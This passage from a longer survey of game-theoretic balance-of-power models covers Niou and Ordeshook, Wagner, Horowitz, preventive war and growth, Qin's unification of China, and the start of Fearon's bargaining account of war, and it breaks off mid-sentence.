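| (22, 21, 20, 19, 18) | Multipolar | Actors 1, 2 and 5, with 61 | Yes |

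Three actors with 5 units each are safe beside two large powers, actors 1 and 2, because actor 2 needs all three to defeat actor 1. But actors are in danger even with 8 units each if there are three large powers, since any two of those powers can win without them.

### What happens to the five-actor rule

This analysis contradicts Kaplan's claim that a stable system needs at least five actors. A system of three can be stable, a system of five can be unstable, and equal actors are safe from elimination whatever their number. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, claim to clear up a confusion between assumptions and conclusions in earlier theories. Kaplan's third rule, that a state should stop fighting before it eliminates a great power, is a good example of this confusion. He assumed that states show restraint, whereas in this model they show it when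 it serves their interests.

This also partly answers the question Kaplan left open in 1961, whether "power-mad" dictatorships would have to follow his rules. They would spare every essential actor as long as they valued their own survival above everything else, but they would not spare an inessential one, however long it had belonged to the system.

The model also changes the case for a fifth actor, which was supposed to protect a victim when one expected defender joined the aggressor. Here the victim needs no loyal defender because it can buy off one of the attackers, so an aggressor has more to fear from its own accomplice than from the other actors. By contrast, the political scientist Quincy Wright, quoted in the same book chapter, wrote in 1942 that any aggressor should expect to meet "an invincible combination of the others".

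A rough calculation illustrates how much the number of actors still matters. The table gives the percentage of divisions in which no actor is predominant and the percentage in which every actor is essential, assuming that all divisions of a fixed total are equally likely.

| Actors | Nobody predominant | Everybody essential | Of the first group, how many are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
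| 4 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 32% | 47% |

With two actors, only an exact tie is stable, and a random division of power has no chance of producing one. Adding actors makes it less likely that one predominates, but more likely that one is not needed by the others. Five actors are somewhat safer than three or four by this measure, though at least one actor can still be eliminated in two thirds of random divisions. Real divisions of power are not random, so these percentages describe the theorem and are not forecasts.

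Three actors need only guard against one of them gaining a majority, but with four or five, an actor can be in danger even when all are well short of half. In the same year, Wagner used a different model to make a more general argument for three.

### Balancers and central powers

Describing each actor by a single number leaves out its location, which matters because an army strong enough to defend an island may be too weak to invade one. Niou and colleagues call this omission a fundamental difficulty in their chapter on geography, and quote Stephen Walt's remark that a Soviet planner's one wish should be to "move his country somewhere else".

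*The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1987) includes location by letting the strength of attack and defence vary with geography. Niou and Ordeshook found that only certain countries can act as a balancer in a stable system, such as Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They also found that a central country, such as Germany from 1871 to 1945, faces different strategic demands than countries on the edge do.

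The earlier example of (40, 35, 25) illustrates the balancer if actor 3 is an island and armies lose two thirds of their strength when they cross the water. Actors 1 and 2 can land only 25 units between them, so actor 3 can hold them off alone. It can also send about 8 units to the mainland. If it helps actor 2, that side has 43 units against 40, and if it helps actor 1, that side has 48 against 35. Actor 3 can therefore decide every war on the mainland without risking its own survival, which neither of the others could do, however skilled its diplomacy.

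A central power has the opposite problem, because it loses some of the protection that mistrust among attackers gives other victims. Suppose that resources are (40, 30, 30) and that actors 2 and 3 can reach each other only through actor 1's territory. Together they have 60 units to its 40. In the ordinary model each would worry that the other might attack it next, but neither can while part of actor 1 remains between them. They can therefore take most of actor 1's resources with little to fear from each other. This gives actor 1 reason to keep at least one neighbour as an ally or to strike before the two combine.

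Niou, Ordeshook and Rose see a fundamental conflict between the idea of a balancer and that of a central power. One plausible reason is that a balancer does best by waiting to see which side is weaker, whereas a central power that waits may find both neighbours already allied against it. The older writers overlooked this difference when they treated the balancer as a role that any sensible government could choose. A fifth power's ability to serve as a balancer depends on its location as well as its strength.

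### Stability without enforceable agreements

The 1986 model uses *cooperative* game theory, which starts from what coalitions can achieve and includes little detail about the order of moves. The model leaves some doubt about whether the actors would carry out the threats and transfers when no one can enforce their promises.

Niou and Ordeshook therefore rebuilt the argument as a *noncooperative* game in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990). The rules of such a game specify who moves when and what each actor can do at each point, and an actor keeps a promise only if that is still its best move when the time comes. They examined two ways all states might keep their sovereignty: the balance of power, in which coalitions form and dissolve as their members' interests change, and collective security, in which states jointly resist whoever attacks first.

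Niou and Ordeshook concluded that "there exists at least one world", though an abstract one, in which anarchy yields stability. This deliberately modest result refutes the claim that independent states must destroy each other unless trade, institutions or a world government restrain them. It does not show that actual states live in such a world, and it becomes less reassuring as one drops more of its assumptions.

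### Horowitz's extension and his objections

Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, argued that the mechanism is more powerful in theory than earlier writers had realised, and listed reasons why it may fail in practice. His two results depend on what it takes to deter an attack.

The stronger requirement is that every threatened country be able to act as a crucial partner in a coalition that deters the threat. Under this requirement, no country that belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition loses any resources. The weaker, traditional requirement is only that a coalition be available to deter each threat, whether or not the victim contributes much to it. Under this one, even countries outside every minimal winning coalition keep all their resources.

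Under the 1986 theorems, actor 5 at (120, 50, 50, 40, 40) had to give up three quarters of its resources to survive, but under either of Horowitz's assumptions it would keep all 40 units. At (80, 80, 60, 40), Horowitz's weaker assumption would also protect actor 4, which is inessential. That is hard to accept without a reason for others to help it. Actors 1, 2 and 3 can divide its resources and all remain safe, so a self-interested state has little reason to stop them. The 1986 result therefore seems the better guide for inessential actors. For essential actors, Horowitz's result and Wagner's objection both suggest that Niou and Ordeshook overstate how much an actor must give up to survive.

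Horowitz's practical objections are easier to see with numbers, here added as illustrations to (120, 80, 60, 40).

- If new weapons favour the attacker, actor 1 may be able to win against a larger coalition. If each unit counts for more than 1.5 in attack, its 120 units outweigh the other three actors' 180.
- A government that hates conflict may stay out of a war it should join. If actor 3 does so, actors 2 and 4 have 120 units and can only hold actor 1 to a draw. If actor 2 stays out, the remaining two have 100 and lose.
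- Old enmities or incompatible forces can prevent the right alliance from forming. If actors 2 and 3 will not fight side by side, the result is the same as if one of them stayed at home.
- When governments are uncertain about who will fight, one that likes taking risks may attack on the chance that a defender stays out.

Horowitz also lists economic growth as an obstacle, which Niou and Ordeshook modeled separately in 1987. Several of these obstacles can occur together. Horowitz proposed that researchers measure which ones matter most instead of asking whether balance-of-power theory is true in general. This is a sensible way to read the theorems, which describe what happens when none of the obstacles is present.

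### When chance decides, or strength cannot change hands

Two later groups of economists changed other assumptions and got quite different results. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) study three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office according to their power. Chance helps decide each conflict, and the losing side is removed from power. Two members may join forces against the third even though both foresee they will turn on each other afterwards.

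For example, suppose that at (40, 35, 25) each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength. Actors 1 and 2 together defeat actor 3 with probability 75²/(75² + 25²), or 90 per cent. If they win, actor 2 then defeats actor 1 with probability 35²/(35² + 40²), or 43 per cent. Actor 2's chance of getting all 100 units is therefore 39 per cent, so on average it ends up with 39 units, compared with the 35 it has now.

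Actor 2 gains on average by joining the attack, but has a 61 per cent chance of losing everything. It would refuse if it put survival first, as in the 1986 model, but accept if it cared only about its average share. Fear of being eliminated next therefore protects a weak actor only if its potential attackers care more about avoiding elimination than about what they would gain.

Economists have also modelled societies in which people form coalitions to eliminate others by force, and the survivors may then turn on each other. In a model by Konstantin Sonin and co-authors, each individual has a certain amount of military power, and a stronger group can eliminate a weaker one. Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin (2010) explain in *A Model of Balance of Power When N>2* that a coalition lasts because the smaller groups inside it that could take over would not last themselves.

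For three individuals at (40, 35, 25), this agrees with Niou and Ordeshook. If any two eliminated the third, the stronger would then eliminate the weaker, so nobody wants to be the weaker partner, and all three survive. Khovanskaya and colleagues find that even temporary binding agreements would change this, because they allow a minimal coalition to form, which destroys the stability of a larger one.

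The two approaches give different results when there is a fourth actor. Suppose that strength stays with its owner and disappears if the owner is eliminated. At (120, 80, 60, 40), actors 2, 3 and 4 together have 180 units and can eliminate actor 1. That leaves (80, 60, 40), where nobody has more than half, so none of them need fear being next. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, actor 1 would save itself by giving 70 units to actor 2, which would then have exactly half. If actor 1 cannot hand over its strength, it has nothing to bargain with, and the strongest of the four is eliminated. The 1986 theorem therefore depends on transferable resources as much as on the fear of being next. An army's experience, a population's loyalty or a research team's skill may be worth a great deal to its owner and still be impossible to trade for survival.

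## Wagner, 1986: the case for three actors

In Wagner's 1986 game, conquest takes time, which can protect an actor that cannot buy its safety. An attacker that dislikes how a war is going can redirect its forces before the war ends, so a victim can survive because one of its attackers comes to need it.

### The rules of the game

Each actor has some resources and decides at whom to aim them. The game's two timing parameters are how fast an attacker absorbs its victim's resources and how long an actor takes to aim its own resources at someone else. The actors choose in turn, and each knows every choice made before its own, so no ally can secretly redirect its forces.

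A victim with two attackers has to decide which of them to resist. Wagner calls the attacker at which the victim aims its forces *opposed*, and an attacker that can take the victim's resources without resistance *unopposed*.

Wagner distinguishes two meanings of "equilibrium". Writers on the balance of power usually mean a division of strength that lasts. Game theorists mean a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Wagner asks whether any equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense allows the system to be unstable, so that an actor disappears.

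### A war that the attackers cannot finish

Suppose that in the system (40, 35, 25), actors 1 and 2 attack actor 3, which aims its forces at actor 2. Actor 1, which is unopposed, absorbs 2 units a week, while actor 2 absorbs 1. An army takes one week to turn around and absorbs nothing during that week.

| End of week | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 | Actors 1 and 2 attack |
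| 2 | 44 | 37 | 19 | The attack continues |
| 4 | 48 | 39 | 13 | Actor 2 starts to turn its forces towards actor 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 39 | 11 | Actors 2 and 3 hold actor 1 to a draw |

If actor 2 started to turn against actor 1 a week later, actor 1 would have 52 units by the time actor 2 finished turning, and could defeat the other two together. Actor 2 also cannot stop actor 1 by itself, because it has 39 units against actor 1's 50. To match actor 1, it needs all 11 units of actor 3, which it was helping actor 1 to plunder a week before.

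Actor 3 does better to resist actor 2, the weaker attacker, because the stronger attacker then grows quickly and alarms its partner sooner. If actor 3 resisted actor 1 instead, actor 2 would grow quickly, but from a lower starting point. Actor 1 would not have to turn against actor 2 until the middle of the seventh week, and actor 3 would end with 3.5 units instead of 11.

Actor 2 could also turn against actor 1 early. If it did so after two weeks, then a week later actors 2 and 3 would together have 54 units to actor 1's 46, and could begin to take resources from it. Actor 3 would then have to keep actor 2 from passing 50, so actor 1 would be safe from elimination for the same reason that actor 3 was. The table shows only one of these possibilities, but Wagner's actors foresee them all.

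The time available to actor 2 is (R/2 − r₁)/a, where a is the rate at which actor 1 gains. Here it is 10/2, or five weeks. If turning takes longer than that, actor 2 should not join the attack, because it could not get out in time. If turning takes three weeks, actor 2 must start after two weeks, and actor 3 ends with 13 units. How much actor 3 keeps therefore depends on how fast actor 1 gains and how fast actor 2 can turn. Wagner calls this precise dependence "somewhat artificial" and considers the general point that allies cannot restrain each other more important.

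### Survival, peace and inequality

Wagner shows that systems with two to five actors can be stable when the total amount of resources is fixed. For each number of actors, at least one division of resources leads to peace as well as survival. At (50, 30, 20), for example, actors 2 and 3 need every unit they have to hold off actor 1. If either aimed part of its forces at the other, actor 1 could break through, so they leave each other alone. Actor 1 cannot defeat both and cannot expect either to join it. The same reasoning applies to (50, 20, 15, 15) and (50, 15, 15, 10, 10).

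Three actors still form the most stable system, in what Wagner calls a well-defined sense. If one of the three is eliminated, the two survivors are safe only if they are exactly equal, so at least one attacker has reason to stop before eliminating the third. But at (30, 30, 30, 10), the three large actors can safely destroy the fourth. Even if one of them took all 10 units, it would have only 40, and the other two could still restrain it. The essential-actor theorem gives the same result for this division. A system of four or five actors can therefore shrink to three, but a system of three does not shrink to two unless one actor is already predominant.

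The more stable peaceful divisions are unequal, perhaps because war can lead away from equality. If a war starts at (34, 33, 33) with actor 1 as the unopposed attacker, the fighting can end at about (50, 33, 17), where nobody can safely help actor 1 get more. Nothing then pushes the system back towards equality.

Although (50, 25, 25) is safer than (34, 33, 33) against the actors' own schemes, it is more vulnerable to outside shocks such as unexpected growth. If actor 1 gains a single unit at (50, 25, 25), it becomes predominant, but a one-unit shift at (34, 33, 33) endangers nobody.

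Wagner also distinguishes bipolar from multipolar stable divisions, and finds that each type behaves to some degree as the older literature said. In (50, 50), for example, each actor has one opponent and relies on itself, whereas in (50, 25, 25), actors 2 and 3 can each be ruined by the other's mistake, which was Waltz's complaint about systems that depend on allies.

### Why trust between two actors endangers the third

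Conflict of interest promotes stability in this game. Actor 2 rescued actor 3 because it feared actor 1. If neither actor 1 nor actor 2 had minded the other's predominance, they would have acted like a single actor with 75 units, and nobody would have helped actor 3.

An enforceable contract can substitute for friendship between two actors. Actors 1 and 2 would both like to move from (40, 35, 25) to (50, 50, 0), which would give them 10 and 15 more units. Without enforcement, the plan fails near the end. At (49, 48, 3), actor 1 needs only 2 of the last 3 units to become predominant, so actor 2 must turn on it before it can take them. The two could solve this problem without a world government by jointly occupying actor 3, with neither able to remove anything without the other's consent. Actor 3 would then disappear.

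Wagner's conclusion that binding agreements may reduce stability contradicted much of the writing on international cooperation at the time. Many of those writers used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Enforcing an agreement to cooperate therefore helps both players. Wagner insists that the balance-of-power game is quite different, even from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When total resources are fixed, two actors that cooperate to gain resources must take them from somebody else.

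### Buying safety before the attackers can react

In the war above, actor 3 lost 14 of its 25 units. It would have given up only 10 by making the pre-emptive gift that Powell and Niou suggested, which Niou and Ordeshook made part of their 1986 theory. Wagner accepted that the gift replaces the war as the game's only equilibrium if the rules allow such a gift and the attackers would rather gain without fighting.

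Wagner replied that the gift must also be made too quickly for the other attacker to respond. Suppose that actor 3 can hand over only 2 units a week. After one week the division is (42, 35, 23), and actor 2 has had time to turn its forces around. Actor 2 offers actor 3 an alliance, which would give them 58 units against actor 1's 42. Actor 3 prefers this to giving away another 8 units, and actor 2 prefers it to letting actor 1 grow. So if actor 1 tries to take advantage of actor 3's gift, it faces both of them.

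Wagner's original rules have no voluntary transfers, but the argument holds whether the resources move by gift or by force, as long as there is time for a counteroffer. The next table compares four cases in which actor 2 needs one week to turn. In the last case, both attackers absorb resources ten times as fast as before.

| How actor 1 gains | Time to gain 10 units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instant gift | None | (50, 35, 15), without a war |
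| Slow gift | Five weeks | Actors 2 and 3 unite at (42, 35, 23) |
| Slow conquest | Five weeks | (50, 39, 11) |
| Fast conquest | Half a week | Actor 1 becomes predominant |

Speed saves the victim in the first row because the giver decides how much to transfer and can stop at exactly 10 units. In the last row, speed destroys the victim because the conqueror decides how much to take and, if it faces no resistance in time, has no reason to stop at 10.

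Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different resources. A government can hand over gold or warships in days, before a rival has moved its army, but a province may take months to garrison and administer. Actor 3 has to give up 10 units to survive in one case and 2 in the other. The argument was still going in 1990, when Niou and Ordeshook rebuilt their theory as a noncooperative game and acknowledged a "continuing dialogue" with Wagner.

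### Objections to three

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* attributes to Wagner the view that tripolar systems are inherently peaceful, because each power expects the third to rescue the victim of any attack. But Wagner showed only that some divisions are peaceful. The war from (40, 35, 25), for example, can occur in a stable system.

Most of Motin's objections are about peace. Three powers have more relationships that can go wrong than two, and they watch each other just as tensely, with little choice of allies. Motin also cites a 1991 mathematical model by the physicist Alvin Saperstein, in which three powers are more prone to violence than two. Wagner could accept all of this, and the frequent wars of the three ancient systems, and still hold that actors are most likely to survive when there are three of them.

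One objection does concern survival. Like Schweller, Motin fears that two powers that trust each other will turn on the third. The same danger exists in Wagner's model, but there such trust is irrational unless something enforces it. Actual governments may trust an ally too long or notice its growth too late. With four or more powers, another might still step in after such a mistake, but with three nobody else can, so the three-power system, the most stable in the model, may also suffer most from a single error.

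Wagner later gave balancing a smaller role. In the 1986 model, the victim's safety came from an ally changing sides or threatening to. In a three-state model that includes bargaining, Wagner (2004) finds that states balance, if at all, to protect themselves against possible outside changes in military strength. Doing so can even make bandwagoning more likely. A system can also be stable without any balancing, since states that can strike bargains reflecting their strength may all survive without forming a coalition.

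### A test with human players

The models assume that every actor works out the consequences of each move. To see whether ordinary people produce similar results, Van Belle ran an online simulation of power politics with seven players in each game. The simulation resembled the models but was much more complicated and less certain, making it an intermediate step between the theory and world politics. Online play also allowed a very large number of games in a short time, enough for statistical analysis.

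Van Belle took four propositions about power, the number of actors and stability from the theoretical literature, including Wagner's article, and turned them into five testable hypotheses. Van Belle then compared the distributions of power during play with the number of players left at the end. For instance, if three is the most stable number, games should stop at three survivors more often than at four or five.

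Analyzing two variables at a time gave clear statistical results, but analyzing several together produced what Van Belle calls "a modest surprise". The two methods can easily disagree here because each elimination both reduces the number of players and enriches somebody. That makes it hard to tell whether a later game is stable because few players remain or because their resources are unequal.

Such games have an advantage over the historical record because researchers can repeat them and do not have to decide afterwards which states counted as great powers. Their weakness is that a defeated player loses only a game. In Wagner's model, the state under attack survives because its attackers fear elimination. A player willing to risk elimination for a chance of outright victory may keep attacking when a government would stop.

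## Growth and preventive war in the 1987 model

In the two models of 1986, actors gain mainly by taking from one another. Real states also grow, and a state that is safe today may expect a neighbour to overtake it within a generation. A war it starts now for that reason is a *preventive war*. Thucydides wrote that Athens and Sparta went to war because Athens was growing and Sparta was afraid. *Preventive war* (1989), a chapter of the book by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, begins with that passage and argues that differences in growth cause conflict as much as the division of resources at any one moment does.

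Niou and Ordeshook (1987) note in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power* that the usual definition of a preventive war refers to countries that grow at different rates. When they added growth to their own theory, they found that an actor can outgrow all its rivals combined even if everyone's investments grow at the same rate.

### Defence now or growth later

The model has two periods. In the first, each actor divides its resources between defence, which protects it immediately, and investment, which it cannot use to fight until the second period. Investments grow at a rate w, so an actor that starts with r units and invests y of them has r + wy in the second period. If w = 1, investments double. Each actor still puts survival first, so it invests as much as it can without exposing itself to elimination in the first period.

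With three actors, each must keep enough resources for defence to cover the difference between the other two actors' resources. If the actors are numbered from strongest to weakest, actor 1 keeps r₂ − r₃, actor 2 keeps r₁ − r₃ and actor 3 keeps r₁ − r₂. With resources of (120, 100, 80), they keep (20, 40, 20) for defence.

| | Resources | Defence | Investment | Second period, if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
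| Actor 1 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 220 |
| Actor 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| Actor 3 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 140 |

Actor 3 has to allow for the other two investing nothing. Actor 1 would then have 120 units and actor 2 would have 100, so actor 3 would need to keep 20 units for it and actor 2 to hold actor 1 to a draw. If it kept only 19, actor 1 would be predominant. Actor 2 needs to keep 40 units for the same reason, because actor 3, its only possible ally against actor 1, has 80. Actor 1 needs to keep only 20, which together with actor 3's 80 would match actor 2's 100.

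Actor 1, the strongest, can therefore invest five sixths of its resources, while the second-strongest can invest only three fifths. If w = 1, Actor 1's share of all resources rises from 40 to 42 per cent, even though everyone's investments grow at the same rate. But it never becomes predominant in the second period, because the other two together start with more than it does and also invest more.

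A difference in growth rates can change that. Suppose the investments of actors 2 and 3 grow by 50 per cent. Together they then have 240 units in the second period, and actor 1 has more than that if its investments grow by more than 120 per cent. This is the familiar case for a preventive war, in which the others can see that one economy is growing much faster than theirs.

### The largest can afford to invest more

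Niou and Ordeshook found that at (120, 80, 60, 40), actor 1 becomes predominant once w exceeds 3, even though w is the same for every actor.

In the simplest case, every actor keeps 40 units for defence, which is all that the weakest has, and invests the rest. With four actors at (40, 40, 40, 40), an actor that kept even one unit less would become inessential, because any two of the others could win without it. The investments are then (80, 40, 20, 0). In the second period actor 1 has 120 + 80w units and the others together have 180 + 60w, so actor 1 has more than the other three combined if w is greater than 3. If w = 4, for example, the division becomes (440, 240, 140, 40), and actor 1 has 51 per cent of the total.

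The threshold is the same if only actor 1 invests. It can spare 20 units because all four actors are still essential at (100, 80, 60, 40). 120 + 20w exceeds the other three actors' combined 180 when w exceeds 3.

In either case the weakest actor cannot invest anything. It needs all its resources to remain useful to the others, so it does not grow while they do. The largest actor has the most left to invest after securing its safety, and this surplus, multiplied by a growth rate common to all, is enough to make it predominant.

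If w is 3, investments quadruple over one period. At 3 per cent a year that takes about 47 years, longer than most governments plan ahead, whereas resources that double every year quadruple in two. The model does not specify how long a period lasts, but a preventive attack makes sense only if the attacking government cares about what happens at the end of the period.

### Which systems are immune to growth

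Some divisions never let an actor become predominant in the second period, whatever the common growth rate. Three actors are safe in this sense if the largest has less than the second-largest plus a third of the smallest:

r₁ < r₂ + r₃/3.

The condition follows from the investment rule. Actor 1 invests r₁ − r₂ + r₃, and each of the others invests r₂ + r₃ − r₁. The condition holds exactly when actor 1 invests less than the other two together. At (120, 100, 80), the limit on r₁ is about 127, so the system meets the condition.

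One system that does not is (45, 35, 20), where the limit is just under 42. The actors keep (15, 25, 10) for defence and invest (30, 10, 10). If w = 1, they end up with (75, 45, 30). Actor 1 then has exactly half the total, and any faster growth makes it predominant.

This test is much stricter than the one for survival without growth. If all divisions of resources among three actors are equally likely, no actor is predominant today in a quarter of them, but only a tenth also meet the condition for growth.

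According to Niou and Ordeshook, four actors are immune only if all are equal. For everyone to survive the first period, r₁ + r₄ must be at least as large as r₂ + r₃, and the difference between these sums is also the amount by which actor 1's investment exceeds everyone else's. Any slack that protects the weakest actor now therefore gives the strongest a lead later. By this arithmetic, exact ties such as (60, 50, 40, 30) are also immune, but they are precarious, because actor 4 becomes inessential if it loses one unit.

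A system at (50, 25, 25), already vulnerable to unexpected growth, is in danger even when everyone's investments grow at the same known rate. Actors 2 and 3 must keep all their resources for defence, while actor 1 can invest nearly all of its own as long as its two rivals are occupied with each other, so almost any growth makes it predominant.

Even a system that is immune is safe for only one round. The next table illustrates this by applying the investment rule repeatedly, starting from (120, 100, 80) with w = 1, and assuming that actors look at most one period ahead and nobody attacks.

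| Round | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 100 | 80 | 40% |
| 1 | 220 | 160 | 140 | 42% |
| 2 | 420 | 240 | 220 | 48% |
| 3 | 820 | 280 | 260 | 60% |

The gap between actors 1 and 2 grows by a factor of 1 + 2w in each round, from 20 to 60, 180 and 540. As the gap widens, actor 2 has to spend more of its resources on defence. After the second round it must keep 200 of its 240 units and can invest only 40, while actor 1 invests 400. At that point actors 2 and 3 have their last chance to act, because they still have a majority of 460 units to actor 1's 420 but can see that actor 1 will be predominant in the next round.

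Later models follow such changes over many periods. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose military strength changes partly by chance and partly through how much they consume. If the countries give enough weight to the future, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. Less patient countries can sustain peace more easily when they are equally strong, or when something keeps inequalities between them from changing. This agrees with the 1987 result that equality helps, but Krainin and Wiseman found no consistent effect of the number of countries. The 1987 model's stricter condition for four actors than for three may therefore depend on details such as its rule about how much each actor can safely invest.

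In *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025), countries divide their power between helping friends and attacking enemies. Their power then grows or shrinks depending on how safe they are. A version without this growth rule classified countries as safe or unsafe in the Second World War with above 70 per cent accuracy in each year.

### Why foresight should prevent predominance

The growth examples so far assume that the other actors let actor 1 invest undisturbed. Niou and Ordeshook argued that they would not. If the others foresee that an actor will become predominant, they can stop it while it still has less than half of all resources, so no actor can become predominant against rivals who look ahead.

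An investor is also weaker than it seems during the first period, because it cannot fight with the resources it has invested. At (50, 25, 25), actor 1 can invest heavily only because actors 2 and 3 distrust each other. Once both expect actor 1 to become predominant, that distrust disappears and they have good reason to combine their 50 units, so actor 1 must keep all 50 of its own for defence.

Several coalitions can stop the growth, and some include the strongest actor, as the following table shows for (120, 80, 60, 40). All four actors remain essential in each new division.

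| Agreement | New division | Actor 1 becomes predominant if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | (120, 80, 60, 40) | 3 |
| Actor 1 gives 5 units to actor 2 | (115, 85, 60, 40) | 7 |
| Actor 1 gives 5 units to actor 3 | (115, 80, 65, 40) | 7 |
| Actor 1 gives 5 units to actor 4 | (115, 80, 60, 45) | 3.5 |
| Actors 2, 3 and 4 take 5 units each from actor 1 | (105, 85, 65, 45) | no rate is high enough |

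If everyone expects w = 4, actor 1 can prevent its own predominance by giving 5 units to actor 2. It has reason to do so because it could lose 15 units to a coalition of all three if it refuses. Nobody could enforce a promise by actor 1 not to abuse its later strength, so it has to give up some of that strength. The others then no longer need a preventive war.

A gift to actor 4, the weakest, does the least good. It strengthens actor 4 but also raises the amount that actors 2 and 3, whose growth could offset actor 1's, must keep for defence. If w = 4, actor 1 would have to give 10 units to actor 4, but only 2 to actor 2 or actor 3. Aid to the most vulnerable state may therefore be a poor way to restrain a rising one.

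The theory predicts that somebody will prevent predominance, but not which coalition will form or which actors will lose resources as a result. The losers may not include the actor that was about to become predominant. In Niou and Ordeshook's example, (60, 60, 60, 30, 30), the three large actors hold 180 of the 240 units and may sacrifice the two small ones. They can divide the small actors' resources to reach (80, 80, 80, 0, 0), which is immune to any common growth rate.

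Without growth, actors 4 and 5 would be safe. Two large actors together have exactly half of all resources, so they need a third member to win, and either small actor could offer to help a large one reach 120 units, which is half the total. With growth, this offer no longer protects the small actors, because an actor that holds half of all resources now is likely to become predominant later, and no other coalition member can safely help it reach that point. An equal division among the three large actors avoids this risk.

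The result therefore implies that no single actor will dominate the system, but it does not guarantee that every actor will survive. Under the 1986 theorems, both outcomes could be achieved together. In the 1987 model, the weakest actors may be eliminated in order to prevent another actor from becoming predominant.

### Qin's unification of China

Niou and Ordeshook raised a counterexample to their own model. In the fourth and third centuries BC, seven large states competed in what is now China. One of them, Qin, eliminated the other six between 230 and 221 BC and founded an empire. Niou and Ordeshook attributed the model's failure to its assumptions that actors know one another's strength, see where events are leading and can ally whenever it is in their interest.

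Qin grew largely through investment. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, describes the reforms Qin began in 356 BC. Qin gave land to all registered men and taxed most of what they produced above subsistence, introduced universal conscription, and built an administration that reached individual households. Before the reforms, it was weaker than the other great powers and started 7 per cent of the wars involving a great power. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 such wars, 54 per cent of the total, and won 47.

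Qin's six rivals formed alliances against it on only eight occasions during those 51 wars. Hui attributes this partly to their fighting one another, since 28 per cent of the great-power wars in the period were attacks among the six. Qin also broke up alliances with bribes and false promises. In 312 BC, when the states of Chu and Qi were allied, Qin offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*.

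It was also unclear at first which state was the most dangerous. Qin caught up with Qi only in 288 BC. Four years later Qin joined a coalition that crushed Qi, so by the time Qin was clearly the main threat, the other states had helped ruin its strongest rival. Even when they could see the threat, they did not unite against it. In 279 BC Zhao agreed to a peace that left Qin free to attack Chu, and Qin seized the western half of Chu's territory.

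In *Balancing in Ancient China*, Qi Haixia puts more weight on how Qin's rivals judged its intentions, arguing that states of the time tolerated the seizure of cities but not the violent annexation of a major power. The states of Wei and Qi crossed that line and faced three determined coalitions, all of which succeeded. Qin took territory piece by piece and made treaties with distant states while it attacked nearby ones, so the others opposed it less firmly. Qi Haixia counts four of the eight coalitions against Qin between 318 and 241 BC as successful, while Hui counts three of eight alliances as having defeated Qin. Both agree that none stopped Qin's rise.

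The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the danger became clear too late. In the model, the others must act while they still have a majority. By 257 BC Qin occupied about half of the system's territory, and Hui estimates that from then on the other six states together could no longer match it. Piecemeal conquest worked partly because no single loss seemed enough to tip the balance.

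Hui also warns against treating such calculations as decisive. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, defeated Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River, although by such calculations it should have managed a draw at best. Qin then bribed officials at the court of Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Neither the victory nor the collapse fits a model in which the larger side always wins and every member of a coalition knows the others' aims.

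The comparison with Europe suggests another reason balancing may have worked better there. From the 1490s, France and the Habsburgs raised armies by hiring mercenaries, borrowing heavily and selling public offices. Hui calls these methods "self-weakening expedients" because they provided soldiers at once but reduced later revenue and the ruler's control over the state. In the terms of the 1987 model, Europe's would-be conquerors gave up future growth for present strength, while Qin's growth supported conquests that made it grow further. Europe may therefore have avoided domination for so long as much because its strongest states invested poorly as because their rivals had foresight.

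## Bargaining models of shifting power, 1995 to 2024

In the 1987 model, fighting uses up no resources. Real wars destroy lives and wealth, and both sides know this before they start. In the 1990s political scientists therefore began to ask why two sides that expect a war do not settle in advance on its likely result and avoid the losses.

### Why a costly war is a puzzle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two players who must divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

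More generally, suppose actor A would win a war against actor B with probability p, and war would cost them c_A and c_B respectively, as fractions of what is at stake. Both prefer peace if A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range exists however uneven the two sides are. If p is 0.8 and each side's cost is 0.1, A accepts any share above 0.7, and B accepts any split that gives A less than 0.9.

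The argument requires that the actors can divide the stake and that neither enjoys gambling. Fearon thought states could usually make the stake divisible by adding money or other issues to a deal. That left two main reasons for rational governments to fight.

One is *private information*. A government knows more than its rival about its own army and willingness to fight, and it can get a better deal by exaggerating both. If each player in the $100 game is sure of winning, each will demand at least $80. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they believed it would not dare to attack. Japan understood both armies much better, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. Fearon found a weakness in this account. A rational government should lower its estimate of its chances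 when a rival stands firm, but he knew of no clear case in which one had done so.

The other reason is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides can see a bargain they prefer to war, but one of them would break it later. This can happen even between fully informed actors, like those in the models of the 1980s.

### When a declining actor fights

Suppose A is rising and B is declining. A would win a war with probability p₁ in this period and p₂ in every later one. In each period A demands a share of a stake worth 1 per period, and B accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake for good. War costs B an amount c, and both actors value each period at δ times the one before it.

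From the second period on, A will leave B only what B could get by fighting at the new odds, which is (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The most that A can offer now is the whole stake for the current period, which is worth 1. B therefore fights at once if

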